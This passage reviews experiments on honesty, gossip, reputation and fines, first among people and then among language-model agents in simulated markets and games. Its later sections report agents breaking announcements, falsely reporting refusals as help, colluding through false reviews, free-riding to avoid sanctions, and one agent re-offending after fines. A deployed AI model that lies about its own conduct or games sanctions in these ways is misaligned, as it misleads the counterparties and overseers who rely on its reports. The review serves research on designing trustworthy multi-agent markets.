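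The setting with punishment also attracted liars. When people who weren't sanctioners chose it, only 42% of their messages were true, compared with 53% when they chose the other setting. They were probably drawn by the trust of receivers there, who believed 86% of the messages they received. A marketplace known for punishing lies may have the same problem, because buyers' trust most benefits sellers that intend to abuse it. Letting honest agents gather in one place doesn't keep dishonest ones out unless the marketplace also screens or expels them.

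Peeters and colleagues contrast this with a public goods experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which most people first chose the setting without sanctions but everyone eventually moved to the one with them. Sanctions there made the group richer by raising contributions. In Peeters and colleagues' experiment, the setting without punishment always paid more, and both settings stayed in use.

### Harsher penalties and rarer checks

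In the experiments above, receivers had to pay to punish, and they punished about half of the lies they had believed. In *Punishing liars* (Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego, 2018), people could impose severe sanctions for free, and both honesty and trust rose substantially. A marketplace could do much the same by holding sellers' deposits and keeping them after a proven lie, since buyers would then have no financial reason to spare a liar.

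Behnk and colleagues then varied the chance that a lie would come to light and found that a moderate level of monitoring worked less well than either a high or a very low one. Calculated self-interest doesn't explain that pattern, because under simple deterrence more checking should never make people less honest. It would therefore be unwise to assume that AI agents would reproduce it. Simple deterrence also implies that a large enough penalty can make up for rare detection. If a lie earns 4 points and a caught liar loses 50, catching one lie in ten is enough, because the average penalty per lie is 5 points.

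Receivers showed similarly high trust at every level of monitoring, so they would have been misled most often at the moderate level, where senders were less honest. As in the Maastricht experiments, receivers' trust was a poor guide to senders' honesty.

Large penalties are also easier to justify in a laboratory, where the computer can identify every false message. If a marketplace wrongly penalises 5% of honest answers by 50 points each, its honest sellers lose an average of 2.5 points per answer, more than half of what a liar in the example stood to gain.

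### When the same people meet again

When partners change every round, a liar's next partner doesn't know about the earlier lies. In theory, honesty should be easier when the same two people keep meeting, because the sender can lose the other person's trust. Wilson and Vespa (2020) tested this in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* and found close to the opposite. Honest communication was a possible equilibrium of their repeated game, but the outcomes were closer to babbling, in which messages carry no information. By contrast, experiments with single meetings had usually found more honesty than theory predicts.

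Wilson and Vespa trace the failure to a disagreement about how to divide the gains from sharing information. To see how this can happen, suppose a seller charges 3 per component and half of the components have been tested. A tested component is worth 10 to the buyer, and an untested one causes 2 in damage.

- If the buyer ignores the seller's answers and always buys, it gains 1 per component on average and the seller earns 3.
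- If the seller answers truthfully and the buyer takes only tested components, the buyer gains 3.5 and the seller earns 1.5.
- If the buyer also raises its price for tested components to 7, the buyer gains 1.5 and the seller earns 3.5.

Truthful answers raise the buyer and seller's combined payoff from 4 to 5, but at the old price the buyer gains more than that increase, leaving the seller worse off. The seller would rather be ignored, so the buyer can't deter lying by threatening to stop listening. At the higher price, both do better with truthful answers than with useless ones, so a patient seller has something to lose by lying.

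Economists call the extra payment to the seller an information rent. Wilson and Vespa found that honest communication emerged when players coordinated on paying one. The result fits Kivinen and Kuzmics' argument that a receiver who depends on one source may get the truth only by not taking full advantage of that source. A marketplace could help by setting a standard premium for verified components, so that each pair of agents doesn't have to work out how to divide the gains.

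Repetition also works better when players can check what others did. Brandts and Charness summarise an experiment by Sell and Wilson in which participants in a repeated public goods game announced what they would contribute next. Most announced more than they gave, but they did so less often when they could check on one another's behaviour. The announcements increased cooperation only when players could check. In this experiment, the possibility of losing a reputation reduced false messages but didn't end them.

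Exposure doesn't necessarily reform a liar, however. Brandts and Charness also describe a bargaining experiment by Boles and colleagues in which the same pairs met repeatedly. People who learned that a partner had deceived them were more likely to reject that partner's later offers. But the deceivers did not become much more generous after their lies came out. (Generosity is only a rough proxy, since a deceiver could improve its offers and still lie about them.)

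### Whether gossip is itself honest

When partners don't meet again, reputations have to spread through gossip. In *Will Any Gossip Do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2017) studied how accurate gossip is and how accurate it needs to be. Participants played trust games between an investor and a partner, and others could learn of a player's conduct through gossip. According to an earlier summary of the paper, there were 360 participants in anonymous networks of 12.

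People passed on a fair amount of inaccurate gossip even without encouragement, and much of it seems to have been meant to punish untrustworthy players. This inaccuracy did not noticeably reduce trust or trustworthiness, perhaps because players were still warned about the right people. If a partner kept most of the money and a gossiper claims they kept all of it, the reader still has good reason to avoid that partner. When the experimenters added a high level of inaccuracy, trust and trustworthiness fell but remained higher than in networks with no gossip.

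A reputation system can therefore improve conduct despite a good deal of false gossip. But the improvement was in how people treated one another's money, and some of the gossip that led to it was dishonest. An agent that exaggerates an offence to make the penalty harsher is making a false accusation, even if the accused did something wrong.

Competing sellers would have more reason to make false reports. In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) tested the effect of competition with 320 participants in one-off trust games. A sizeable minority of messages were lies, and competition between the people exchanging gossip doubled how often they lied.

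The extra lies had no discernible effect on trust. Peters and Fonseca say this is because the people being gossiped about did not respond to the lies, and because some lies made the players better off. They conclude that lies need not stop gossip from supporting reputations and may even help it do so.

Among investors whose partner was trustworthy, those who acted on a true message earned more than those who acted on one that misrepresented the partner, whether or not the gossipers were competing. Investors who acted on messages that merely exaggerated earned about as much as those who acted on true ones when the gossipers were not competing, but less when they were.

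Average trust can thus stay level while some readers lose money because a rival misled them. An honest seller's agent could likewise lose a sale to such a report. The volume of trade may not reveal this kind of harm, so a marketplace that wants to find it has to compare reports with what the accused agent did.

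## Experiments with promises, gossip and reputation among language-model agents

People who keep meeting the same partner don't reliably become honest with each other. Language-model agents might be more honest than people because they can consult an exact record of what everyone promised and did, or less honest because much of the honesty in the human experiments came from people who disliked lying, which agents may not. Researchers have tested agents with repetition alone and with gossip and written reputations.

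### When the same agents keep meeting

Shi and colleagues ran ten-round games with five agents. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. The agents announced in turn, so later speakers knew what earlier ones had announced. After each round, every agent saw all the announcements, actions and earnings. It then gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, and read these notes before planning its next move. Each agent therefore kept its own record of the others' reputations, but it could not fine anyone or leave the group.

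In the basic version, all five agents ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in the first round and then in the tenth. Each percentage comes from 100 announcements.

| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bill | A cheap or an expensive dish, when all split the bill equally | 90%, 92% | 100%, 21% | 96%, 98% |
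| Crowded bar | To go, which pays only if fewer than half go, or to stay home | 46%, 43% | 39%, 27% | 100%, 99% |
| Shared lake | How many fish to catch, up to 5; if the total passes 15, nobody gets any | 86%, 71% | 95%, 41% | 31%, 7% |
| Volunteer | To volunteer and gain nothing, or to hold back, which gains 1 if somebody else volunteers and loses 5 if nobody does | 10%, 33% | 60%, 58% | 98%, 70% |
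| Public goods | How many of 5 tokens to put into a fund that grows by half and goes to everyone equally | 97%, 5% | 100%, 8% | 89%, 90% |
| Weakest link | How much effort to make, when rewards depend on the lowest effort in the group | 57%, 11% | 0%, 0% | 72%, 10% |

Agents broke 70% of their announcements in the first round and 44% in the tenth, averaged over the 18 combinations of game and model. The rate fell by at least 15 percentage points in nine combinations, but it changed by 3 points or less in seven and rose by 23 points for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game. The prompts didn't give the number of rounds, so the agents couldn't plan to lie in the last one.

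Over all ten rounds, the share of announcements that agents broke ranged from 0% for Claude in the weakest-link game to 98.6% for Llama in the crowded-bar game. Each model's rate varied widely from game to game. Claude's highest was 62%, in the volunteer game, and Llama's lowest was 10%, in the shared-lake game. This is a problem for reputation, because an agent's honesty in one kind of deal may be a poor guide to its honesty in another.

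Cheap-talk theory predicts some of the pattern. Under the theory, announcements should be most reliable where the agents' interests coincide. Agents broke the fewest announcements in the weakest-link game, where everyone does best if all make the greatest effort. They broke an average of 13% in that game, compared with 74% in the shared-bill game.

Some of the broken announcements were changes of mind. GPT-5.2 had announced what it privately planned to do in about 95% of the cases where it broke its word in the volunteer game, and in about two-thirds of those in the crowded-bar game. The best action in both games depends on what the others do, so an agent that meant to go to the bar has good reason to stay home if four others announce that they are going. A marketplace that fined every broken announcement would often fine agents for responding sensibly to new information.

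The planning prompt contained separate questions about what each agent would do and what it would announce. This may have encouraged lying by suggesting that the two could differ.

### Truthful announcements without cooperation, and the reverse

The public goods game shows that truthfulness and cooperation may have little to do with each other. By the tenth round, GPT-5.2 agents broke only 5% of their announcements, but they had learned to announce truthfully that they would give almost nothing. They earned 5.03 each, while agents earn 5.00 each if none of them contributes and 7.50 if they all contribute everything. Claude agents became about as truthful but contributed an average of 2.1 of their 5 tokens.

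False announcements did not always hurt anyone. The Llama diners that announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one are an example. In the crowded-bar game, Llama agents announced that they would go and then stayed home, perhaps to discourage the others from going. Nobody was exploited, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each. In the shared-bill game, GPT-5.2 agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but everyone did the same and trust scores stayed close to the minimum. A promise that nobody believes does the listener no further harm, but it makes the channel useless for anyone with something true to announce.

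### Groups that mix models

Agents in a market will run on different models, so Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents of one model among agents of another. The results are clearest in the shared-bill game. In any round, a diner who orders the expensive dish ends up exactly 5 ahead of one who orders the cheap dish, because both pay the same share of the bill and the expensive dish gives 5 more enjoyment.

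A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round on average, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. In all-Llama groups, agents earned 2.99. The payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish essentially every time, while the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

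Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama behaves as if an announcement were a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. That fits the groups with GPT agents, who broke 79% of their announcements, mostly by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. It fits the groups with Claude agents less well. Those agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so they must usually have announced the expensive dish truthfully, and Llama still ordered the cheap one about half the time. Llama also kept losing to the GPT agents even though it correctly rated them as untrustworthy, with average trust scores below 2 out of 5.

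So being deceived was probably only part of the trouble. Llama's habit of ordering the cheap dish worked well among agents that shared it and badly among agents that didn't. An accurate record of who can be trusted protects an agent only if the agent acts on it. (The result isn't entirely consistent, either. With two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the reported averages put the Llama agents ahead by 2.85.)

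Mixing models sometimes made announcements more truthful. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements in the shared-bill game when they played each other, but only 19–27% when Claude agents were in the majority. Every agent still ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

One agent can earn much more than others without taking anything from them. In the crowded-bar game, one Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 a round among four Llama agents, which earned 0.04. (The paper's text puts the gaps in this game below 0.40, which doesn't match its detailed results.) The Llama agents also stayed home and earned about nothing in groups of their own, so Claude's gain came from seats at the bar that nobody else was using.

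### Gossip among agents that never meet twice

*CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language-model agents. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, repeated interaction brings about cooperation, but this deteriorates when an agent's partners vary. The benchmark measures cooperative acts and doesn't record whether agents keep their word.

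Zhu and colleagues tested whether gossip could make up for never meeting the same partner twice. Nine agents played a donation game in which helping took 1 point from the donor and gave 5 to the recipient. Each of the 36 possible pairs met once, with one agent as the donor, so every agent decided four times whether to help. The prompts described the agents as rational and interested only in their own payoffs.

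Each agent had two modules, both prompts to a language model. The agent used the action module to decide whether to help, based on its own memory and a public log of gossip. The gossip module let the recipient broadcast a message about the donor. The recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote fewer than 150 words, which stayed in the log.

The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors helped. In every column but the third, the agents expected the game to go on indefinitely, though it stopped after 36 rounds. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a written message.

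| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
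| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |
| Average | 6 | 86 | 19 | 43 | 77 |

Gossip raised helping from 6% of decisions to 86%, a much larger effect than in most of the human experiments. But these agents hardly cooperated at first, whereas people usually start out cooperating a fair amount. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and some models varied a lot between runs, so small differences are unreliable.

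The table measures cooperation but not the accuracy of the gossip. Recipients generally praised donors that helped. When a donor refused, recipients running on the last four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, mostly criticised it, while the other recipients mostly commented neutrally. Some messages were false. A recipient running on Gemini thanked a donor for cooperating when it had refused, and one running on Qwen condemned a donor for refusing when it had helped. Neither recipient had an obvious motive to mislead, so these may have been errors.

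#### A market with reviews

A second experiment is closer to the running example. Six sellers each chose to supply high or low quality, and low quality always earned the seller 1 more on a given sale. Six buyers could each buy nothing, a cheap standard product, or an expensive customised one that was worth buying only if its quality was high. Buyers then posted public reviews.

Averaged over the eight models, sellers supplied high quality 20% of the time without reviews and 68% with them. Purchases of the customised product rose from 12% to 46%. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner had the best result, with 99% high quality and 95% customised purchases.

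Buyers sometimes trusted sellers less than the sellers' conduct justified. With these payoffs, a buyer should choose the customised product whenever high quality is more likely than low. Yet when Kimi ran the agents, sellers supplied high quality 99% of the time and buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time. Those sellers earned 0.76 a round, compared with 1.05 without reviews. If good conduct goes unrewarded for long, sellers have little reason to continue it. People in the Maastricht experiments made the opposite mistake and trusted messages more than they should have.

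The experiment shows that reviews can improve quality, but it did not test whether they would also stop sellers from making false claims, because sellers in this market made no claims about their products.

### Whether a simple score would do

Zhu and colleagues' results support the conclusion that agents must agree on what a binary signal means. When the agents weren't told that 1 was good and 0 was bad, o4-mini helped only 20% of the time. With that one convention added, it helped 99% of the time, about as often as with written gossip. Zhu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that binary signals can't fully replace written gossip, which can also express approval and warn others about what to expect. Four models did help less with the agreed signals than with written gossip, but the differences are within the range that five runs could produce by chance.

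A marketplace could therefore get most of the benefit by publishing a simple, clearly defined score. A score is also easier than written praise to check against a test result.

Agents may also be able to learn a convention that others already follow. In Lin and colleagues' learning method, described earlier as a way for an agent to choose ratings of others that benefit itself, ratings have no built-in meaning. The method trains a small decision rule, not a language model. The agent watches public behaviour and models how each of the others responds to ratings. It then estimates the effect of giving slightly more. A larger gift immediately lowers the agent's own payoff, but it may improve its rating, and later partners may then give it more. Suppose each unit given takes 1 from the donor and brings the recipient 5. If giving 0.1 more leads later partners to give the agent 0.03 more in total,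 the agent loses 0.10 and gains 0.15, so it gives more.

Standard learning methods failed at this task because the reward for a good rating arrives late and through many other agents. Lin and colleagues' agent had it easier because the population's rules were already fixed. The nine agents in Zhu and colleagues' test all had to settle on a meaning simultaneously, with only four decisions each. Neither experiment rewarded ratings for being true.

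### Agents that always refuse, and agents that lie about it

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped and never sent a message. The others helped it less and less as its record grew. Since no pair met twice, they must have learned about it from gossip. The test leaves out one of the hardest problems in the theory, which is that an agent that rightly refuses to help a cheat risks looking like a cheat itself. Here the only witness to such a refusal was the cheat, which stayed silent, so the refusal never appeared on anyone's record.

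In another test, two colluding agents always refused, falsely praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders, and they discounted accusations that didn't match their own experience. This is encouraging, but agents that meet only once have few chances to praise each other, whereas two sellers in a real marketplace could post unlimited glowing reviews of each other.

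#### Donors that describe their own conduct

Zhu and colleagues measured honesty directly in only one of their tests. In that test, donors could publish a report of their own actions alongside the recipient's message. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that donors that helped always reported it truthfully.

| Model | Donors helped | Self-reports that were true | Refusals that donors reported as help |
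|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 73% | 88% | about 45% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 92% | 91% | nearly all |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | about 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | nearly all |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 22% | 49% | about 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | about 50% |

Five of the eight models have honesty rates of 88% or more, but these rates include reports from agents that had just helped and so had no reason to lie. Among agents that had refused to help, the rate of lying ranged from about a third to nearly 100%. GPT-4o Mini, with 91% true reports overall, seems to have been no more honest about its refusals than Llama, with 15%. A marketplace should therefore measure an agent's honesty in cases where the agent would have lost something by telling the truth. For example, if a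 seller has tested all its components, its truthful answers don't show whether it would lie about an untested one.

Agents also helped less often when there were self-reports. The average rate of helping fell from 86% to 58%, and most of the drop came from three models: Llama (94% to 15%), Kimi (73% to 22%) and Qwen (69% to 0%). Qwen's written reasoning in one case suggests why. It predicted that the recipient would report the refusal truthfully but that later readers would be unsure which of the two conflicting reports to believe, so it refused and claimed to have helped. But every Qwen agent refused, so none of them earned anything.

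The agent cards that sellers now publish are also self-reports. Even if buyers don't believe the cards, sellers may behave worse if they think a false claim could obscure the record.

### Written reputations and cutting ties

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let 20 agents choose their partners, which agents in Zhu and colleagues' games couldn't do. After two agents interact in their system, RepuNet, each describes the other's conduct and gives it a score from −1 to 1. Each agent does the same for its own conduct, to keep track of how others probably see it. It then decides whether to stay connected to its partner and whether to gossip about that partner. An agent that hears gossip can revise its description of the target and cut its tie to them. The language model makes all these judgements in response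 to prompts, without a formula.

The agents, all running on GPT-4o Mini, played three games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two partners does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, a trustee proposed how to split the proceeds of an investment. The investor then handed over money, which doubled, and the trustee either kept to the agreed split or didn't. The table gives the final cooperation rates, averaged over five runs.

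| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no written reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Written reputations accounted for most of the difference in cooperation, and gossip added only 2 to 4 points to them. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, because these agents could meet again and judge partners from experience, so they needed gossip less. (Cooperation fell below 20% only when both reputations and gossip were missing, although the paper's text attributes the drop to missing reputations alone.) Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, and those that cheated ended up with few partners.

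About 90% of the gossip messages in the energy-saving game were positive, an unusually high share, and agents talked most about those with good reputations. A newcomer can use such gossip to find good partners but gets little warning about bad ones.

The investment game comes closest to testing honesty, because the split a trustee proposes is a promise. Trustees kept to it 17% of the time without the system and 98% of the time with it. Ren and colleagues call the broken agreements dishonesty, but they didn't record what trustees intended when making the offer. The result therefore measures whether trustees kept their promises, and some who broke them may have meant them at the time.

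Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on planting altruistic agents in the group. They are partly right, since Ren and colleagues gave some of their agents a preference for collective welfare and others a preference for their own gain, without stating how many of each. But cooperation still collapsed without RepuNet, so the altruistic agents couldn't sustain it alone. The experiment can't show whether RepuNet would work in a market where every operator instructs its agent to maximise profit.

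The choice of model matters here as well. In Zhu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o Mini was the model most inclined to help for no selfish reason. It helped 36% of the time without gossip and 96% of the time before a known last round. Ren and colleagues' main figures come from an unusually cooperative model, although they also tested three others to check robustness.

### Whether stronger reasoning makes agents less cooperative

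*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free riders in public goods games. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped every time when Zhu and colleagues gave it gossip. The two findings are consistent if reasoning makes agents follow incentives more closely, whether the incentives favor free riding or helping.

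The best evidence for this comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, which Zhu and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made the model's cooperation depend more on whether helping was in its interest. With gossip and a long future, it helped 100% of the time with reasoning and 94% without. When the agents were told to value each round only a tenth as much as the one before, so that helping was no longer in their interest, it helped 0% of the time with reasoning and 27% without. In a variant of the game where both partners chose at once, again with gossip and a long future, it cooperated 100% of the time with reasoning and 68% without.

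o4-mini showed the same sensitivity, helping 1% of the time when the weight on the next round was 0.1 and 97% of the time when it was 0.5. This is in line with the c/b condition, which puts the threshold here at 0.2. GPT-4o Mini helped every time at both weights. Across all eight models, those that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models helped 85% of the time with gossip and the others 87%, so reasoning doesn't raise or lower cooperation in general.

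Zhu and colleagues told the agents to be rational and selfish and explained how to check whether deviating once would benefit them. These instructions may have exaggerated the effect, but DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still helped every time when the researchers removed the explanation.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones reason much better. If the pattern holds, an operator that wants only profit will have an agent that keeps its word while its reputation is worth more than what it would gain by lying, and that quickly notices when this changes. Zhu and colleagues tested self-reports only in the game with no known end. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always helped in that game, so it never had a refusal to hide. Nobody has yet checked what it would report about a refusal just before a last round it knew was coming.

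## Experiments with fines and sanctions among language-model agents

A fine takes something away from an agent immediately, while a bad reputation takes away only future business, so a fine might restrain even an agent that is about to leave the market. But somebody has to impose the fine, often at their own expense, and it works only if the offender then behaves differently. Researchers have studied both how language-model agents impose sanctions and how they respond to them, using common funds, shared fisheries and simulated crimes. The experiments measured cooperation or rule-following, so they don't show whether fines make messages more truthful.

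### Whether agents pay to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents at a time play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's fund. The fund grew by 60% and was split equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend further tokens on one another, and each token either took 3 from its target as a punishment or gave it 1 as a reward. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

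In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows are reasoning models.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | near 0% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
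| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

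All the free riders were reasoning models. The worst of them often chose the group without sanctions, and o1-mini did so 72% of the time. In one round there, its stated reason was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Liars could likewise avoid a marketplace's fines if they were able to sell somewhere else.

The agents' earnings also give a rough estimate of how much they punished, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment removes 4 from the group. By this estimate, GPT-4o agents spent almost nothing on punishment, and o3-mini agents on high effort spent about 2.6 tokens each per round. The o3-mini agents ended up with less than if nobody had contributed or punished, though this was a single run. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite.

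GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished, but none of them was a free rider, so they had little reason to. Their low rate of punishment therefore isn't proof of second-order free riding.

Agents can also punish too much. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents, each on a different model, play a ten-round public goods game with punishment. When agents could announce one word to the group, the contribution rate rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. The fund again grew by 60%, so the extra contributions must have raised the group's earnings before punishment, and punishment must have destroyed more than that gain.

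Whom agents punish also matters. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with people. At three sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors. The pattern also changed with the wording of the prompt, so Teo treats it as a finding that still needs replication.

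An operator can avoid some of these problems by telling its agent when to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight Llama 3 70B agents split restaurant bills, each with a strategy written into its prompt. The "moralists" ordered the cheap meal and punished anyone who ordered the expensive one and, as in Boyd and Richerson's model, anyone who failed to punish. The agents followed these instructions very reliably. Second-order free riding is therefore no obstacle if every operator includes the duty to punish in its agent's prompt, but an operator saves money by leaving it out and relying on other operators' agents.

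### Whether punishment changes what agents do

In Teo's experiment, Qwen agents that could punish one another contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less than those that couldn't, whereas people who can punish one another contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round than people who can't. The agents also did not retaliate, as the amount of punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the amount it gave out in the next.

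Teo's explanation is that these agents don't adapt during a game. "Level-k" theory classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about others, and Teo thinks a model settles on a level that suits the general type of game and then keeps it. This fits the finding that the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, while people's contributions fall. The explanation may not apply to stronger models, since Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models turned selfish in a round they knew was the last.

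A simpler possible explanation for the lack of revenge is that agents didn't know they had been punished. Punishment was anonymous, and the published prompts show agents past contributions and earnings but not the punishments they received. The software also counted any reply it couldn't read as zero punishment, so agents may have punished more than was recorded.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied punishment in a shared fishery. Ten agents saw how much effort others put into fishing and how well they did. Each round they voted on a community rule written in ordinary language, and each could fine a neighbour for breaking it. When the researchers switched punishment off partway through a run with simple rule-following programs, the fish ran out sooner. Punishment was always available in the language-model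 runs, so its effect there is unknown.

The language-model runs suggest that agreeing on a rule helps groups last longer. Groups that voted on a rule but couldn't learn from one another's success lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that could do neither. However, a run ended as soon as one agent starved, and a fine could push an agent into starvation, so removing an overfisher this way counted as a collapse. Under the listed settings, an agent also lost nothing by punishing, so it saved nothing by leaving punishment to others.

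Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' agents responded to punishment, but most of that response was built into the experiment. Prompts told the "reluctant cooperators" to order the expensive meal until someone punished them and the cheap one from then on. Agents could also switch to a more successful agent's strategy, according to a fixed formula. The reluctant cooperators' strategy took over when the model decided how large the penalties were, but died out when the researchers set the penalty at three or six times what the punisher paid. The experiment had only six runs.

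### A town with one persistent offender

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports the most detailed test of sanctions, with 79 runs across four studies. The researchers pre-registered each study, fixing its hypotheses and methods in advance, and published every run. They have an interest in the results, because two of them designed the CoordX protocol that the studies test and all three designed its system of rules.

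Ten agents, all running on the same version of xAI's Grok, lived in a simulated town for two or three days of game time and took one turn each game hour. The researchers chose Grok as a hard case because a town of Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation, Emergence World. Each agent had a character profile and could work, talk and vote. It could also punch or intimidate other agents, steal from them, or set fire to buildings. None of these offences was lying, and the researchers did not measure whether agents misled one another.

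Under the protocol, agents sign every action, and the signed entries form a shared record that nobody can alter. The rules can also block a forbidden action before it takes effect. In Study 1, signing alone did not meaningfully change how agents behaved, while blocking all four offences reduced them to zero by design. Some runs allowed a limited number of each offence. In one of these, agents reached the limit on intimidation and then started punching.

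Studies 2 and 3 tested punishment. A victim or witness could report an offence, and the software immediately fined the offender if either witnesses or the signed record proved the report. The fine reduced the offender's Influence, a score that affected its pay. Agents had to go to the police station to report in Study 2 but could report from anywhere in Study 3. Each row of the table totals five runs, which lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3. One agent, Anchor, has its own column.

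| Condition | Offences by Anchor | Offences by the other nine | Reports | Proven reports | Offences against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 2, witnesses | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Study 2, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Study 3, witnesses | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| Study 3, signed record | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

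Anchor, an agent with a profile instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", kept committing offences despite being fined. It received 54 of the 57 fines in Study 3. The median time from a fine to the same agent's next offence was one game hour, which was its next turn. Agents offended again after 49 of the 57 fines, and seven of the other eight fines came just before a run ended. Anchor committed about 10 offences a day without enforcement, compared with about 17 a day with enforcement in Study 2 and 12 in Study 3.

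The other nine agents may have responded a little to enforcement. Together they committed 2.6 offences a day without it, and 0.6 and 1.1 a day when the signed record supplied the proof. With witnesses, they committed 1.2 a day in Study 2 but 2.8 in Study 3. The prompts also differed. Agents in the signed-record runs read that "a reported crime is always proven", which may have deterred them more than the fines did.

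#### Why offending still paid

In Study 3, 92% of reports led to a conviction with the signed record, compared with 42% with witnesses. The researchers set the witness rates themselves, so the gap doesn't show that agents make poor witnesses. With witnesses, the software accepted a report that matched a real offence with a fixed probability based on police statistics from New South Wales, such as 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft. With the signed record, it accepted every report that matched an offence, and 36 of the 39 reports did, so the 92% measures how often the agents' accusations were accurate. The agents had little reason to lie in those reports, since a false one could not succeed.

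The fines were also too rare to make offending unprofitable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence and that a proven report took away 210, so at least 38% of such offences (80/210) would have to be fined. Agents would therefore have to report 38% of them if every report were proven, or 78% if proof depended on witnesses. In Study 3, they made only about one report for every three offences.

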